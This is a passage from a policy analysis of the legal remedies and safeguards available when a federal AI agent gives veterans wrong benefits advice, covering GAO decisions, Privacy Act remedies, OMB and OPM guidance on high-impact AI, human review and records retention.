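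An agency can sometimes cover the cost of its own mistake. GAO's *B-270151.3* concerned interest on a "military deposit", a payment that lets a civilian employee count earlier military service toward a pension. The law did not allow the government to waive the interest, but OPM's instructions let an agency pay any extra interest its mistake had caused, if the agency had authority to spend money for that purpose.

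Congress can also pass a law for particular people, as it did for service members who had lost money by joining the wrong retirement plan on bad advice. Separate laws on waiving debts or correcting military records may also help, depending on their terms.

A general law would help more people. In 1989 Congress passed one for people who had not applied for Social Security benefits because the agency misinformed them. They count as having applied on the day they got the wrong information, or on the day they became eligible if that was later. The law refers to misinformation from "any officer or employee" of the agency. A similar law for military benefits should mention software, or someone could argue that an AI agent's mistakes do not count.

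The remedy depends heavily on what kind of mistake the agent makes.

| Mistake | Main remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| It promises money the law does not allow | A law passed by Congress, or existing authority for the agency to pay | Courts cannot order the payment |
| It tells an eligible person not to apply | Apply anyway | The deadline may have passed |
| It repeats an error in the person's file | Correction under the Privacy Act, then review and a lawsuit | The person has to notice the error |
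| It shows the file to someone else | A Privacy Act lawsuit | Damages require an intentional or willful violation |

*Richmond* does not block payment to an eligible veteran who is wrongly told not to apply, because Congress has already authorized the payment, but the veteran first has to find out that the answer was wrong.

### Whether leaving decisions to specialists is enough

Leaving benefits decisions to HRC's specialists would not have protected the veteran with the overtime offer, who made the important decision alone.

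M-25-21's list of presumed high-impact uses includes a person's "ability to apply for" critical benefits, and an agent that wrongly discourages someone from applying affects that ability. Vought also listed cases in which AI "silently declines to take an action" among those that can create risk. Both points weigh against an argument HRC could make, that the memo's safeguards do not apply because answering a question is not an agency decision or action.

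Routing can have a similar effect if an agent answers a message with a link to a policy page instead of passing the message to a specialist who would recognize a possible claim.

Kupor's memo offers the most useful official test for case summaries, although it is about civilian hiring. In Kupor's view, an AI summary is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on that record. If officials simply approve what the AI produces, the use is high-impact, even if a person signs every decision.

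This complicates Salesforce's promise that summaries will spare front-line analysts from reading long case histories. An analyst who makes a sensitive decision without reading the file may be using the summary as a principal basis for that decision. HRC has a good argument that the safeguards do not apply if the analyst reads the whole file.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thinks Kupor's approach leaves too much out. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), Anex-Ries said that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" without an agency considering it high-impact. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argued that agencies had been too cautious and that AI used alongside human judgment leads to better outcomes.

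Kupor's test is sound if officials read the files, but a signature does not prove that they did. HRC could check by recording which documents an analyst opened before deciding and having a second specialist redo a sample of cases without the summaries.

#### Human review, logs and approved sources

Human review takes staff time. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department IT official, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after government cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would instead give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. Those measures are good protection against an agent that reaches data it should not have, but they would do little about a polite, well-sourced answer that is wrong. HRC would probably catch such errors only by having specialists check a sample of answers.

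If HRC keeps its audit logs, they would help it find and contact other people who got the same wrong answer. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reported in August on new guidance about which AI material agencies must preserve. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a saved answer is likely to be a federal record if staff use it for official business, and an audit trail is likely to be one if an agency uses it in an investigation.

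The guidance allows agencies to destroy some short-lived records once they no longer need them. HRC should not be quick to destroy records of conversations about benefits, because people generally have two years to bring a Privacy Act lawsuit, and the effect of wrong advice may take longer than that to appear.

Salesforce also says the agents will use only approved sources. That should prevent many errors, but it would not have helped Richmond. The outdated form he received came from OPM, the agency in charge of the pension, and had been correct when OPM wrote it in 1981. HRC would therefore need to remove old policies from those sources promptly.
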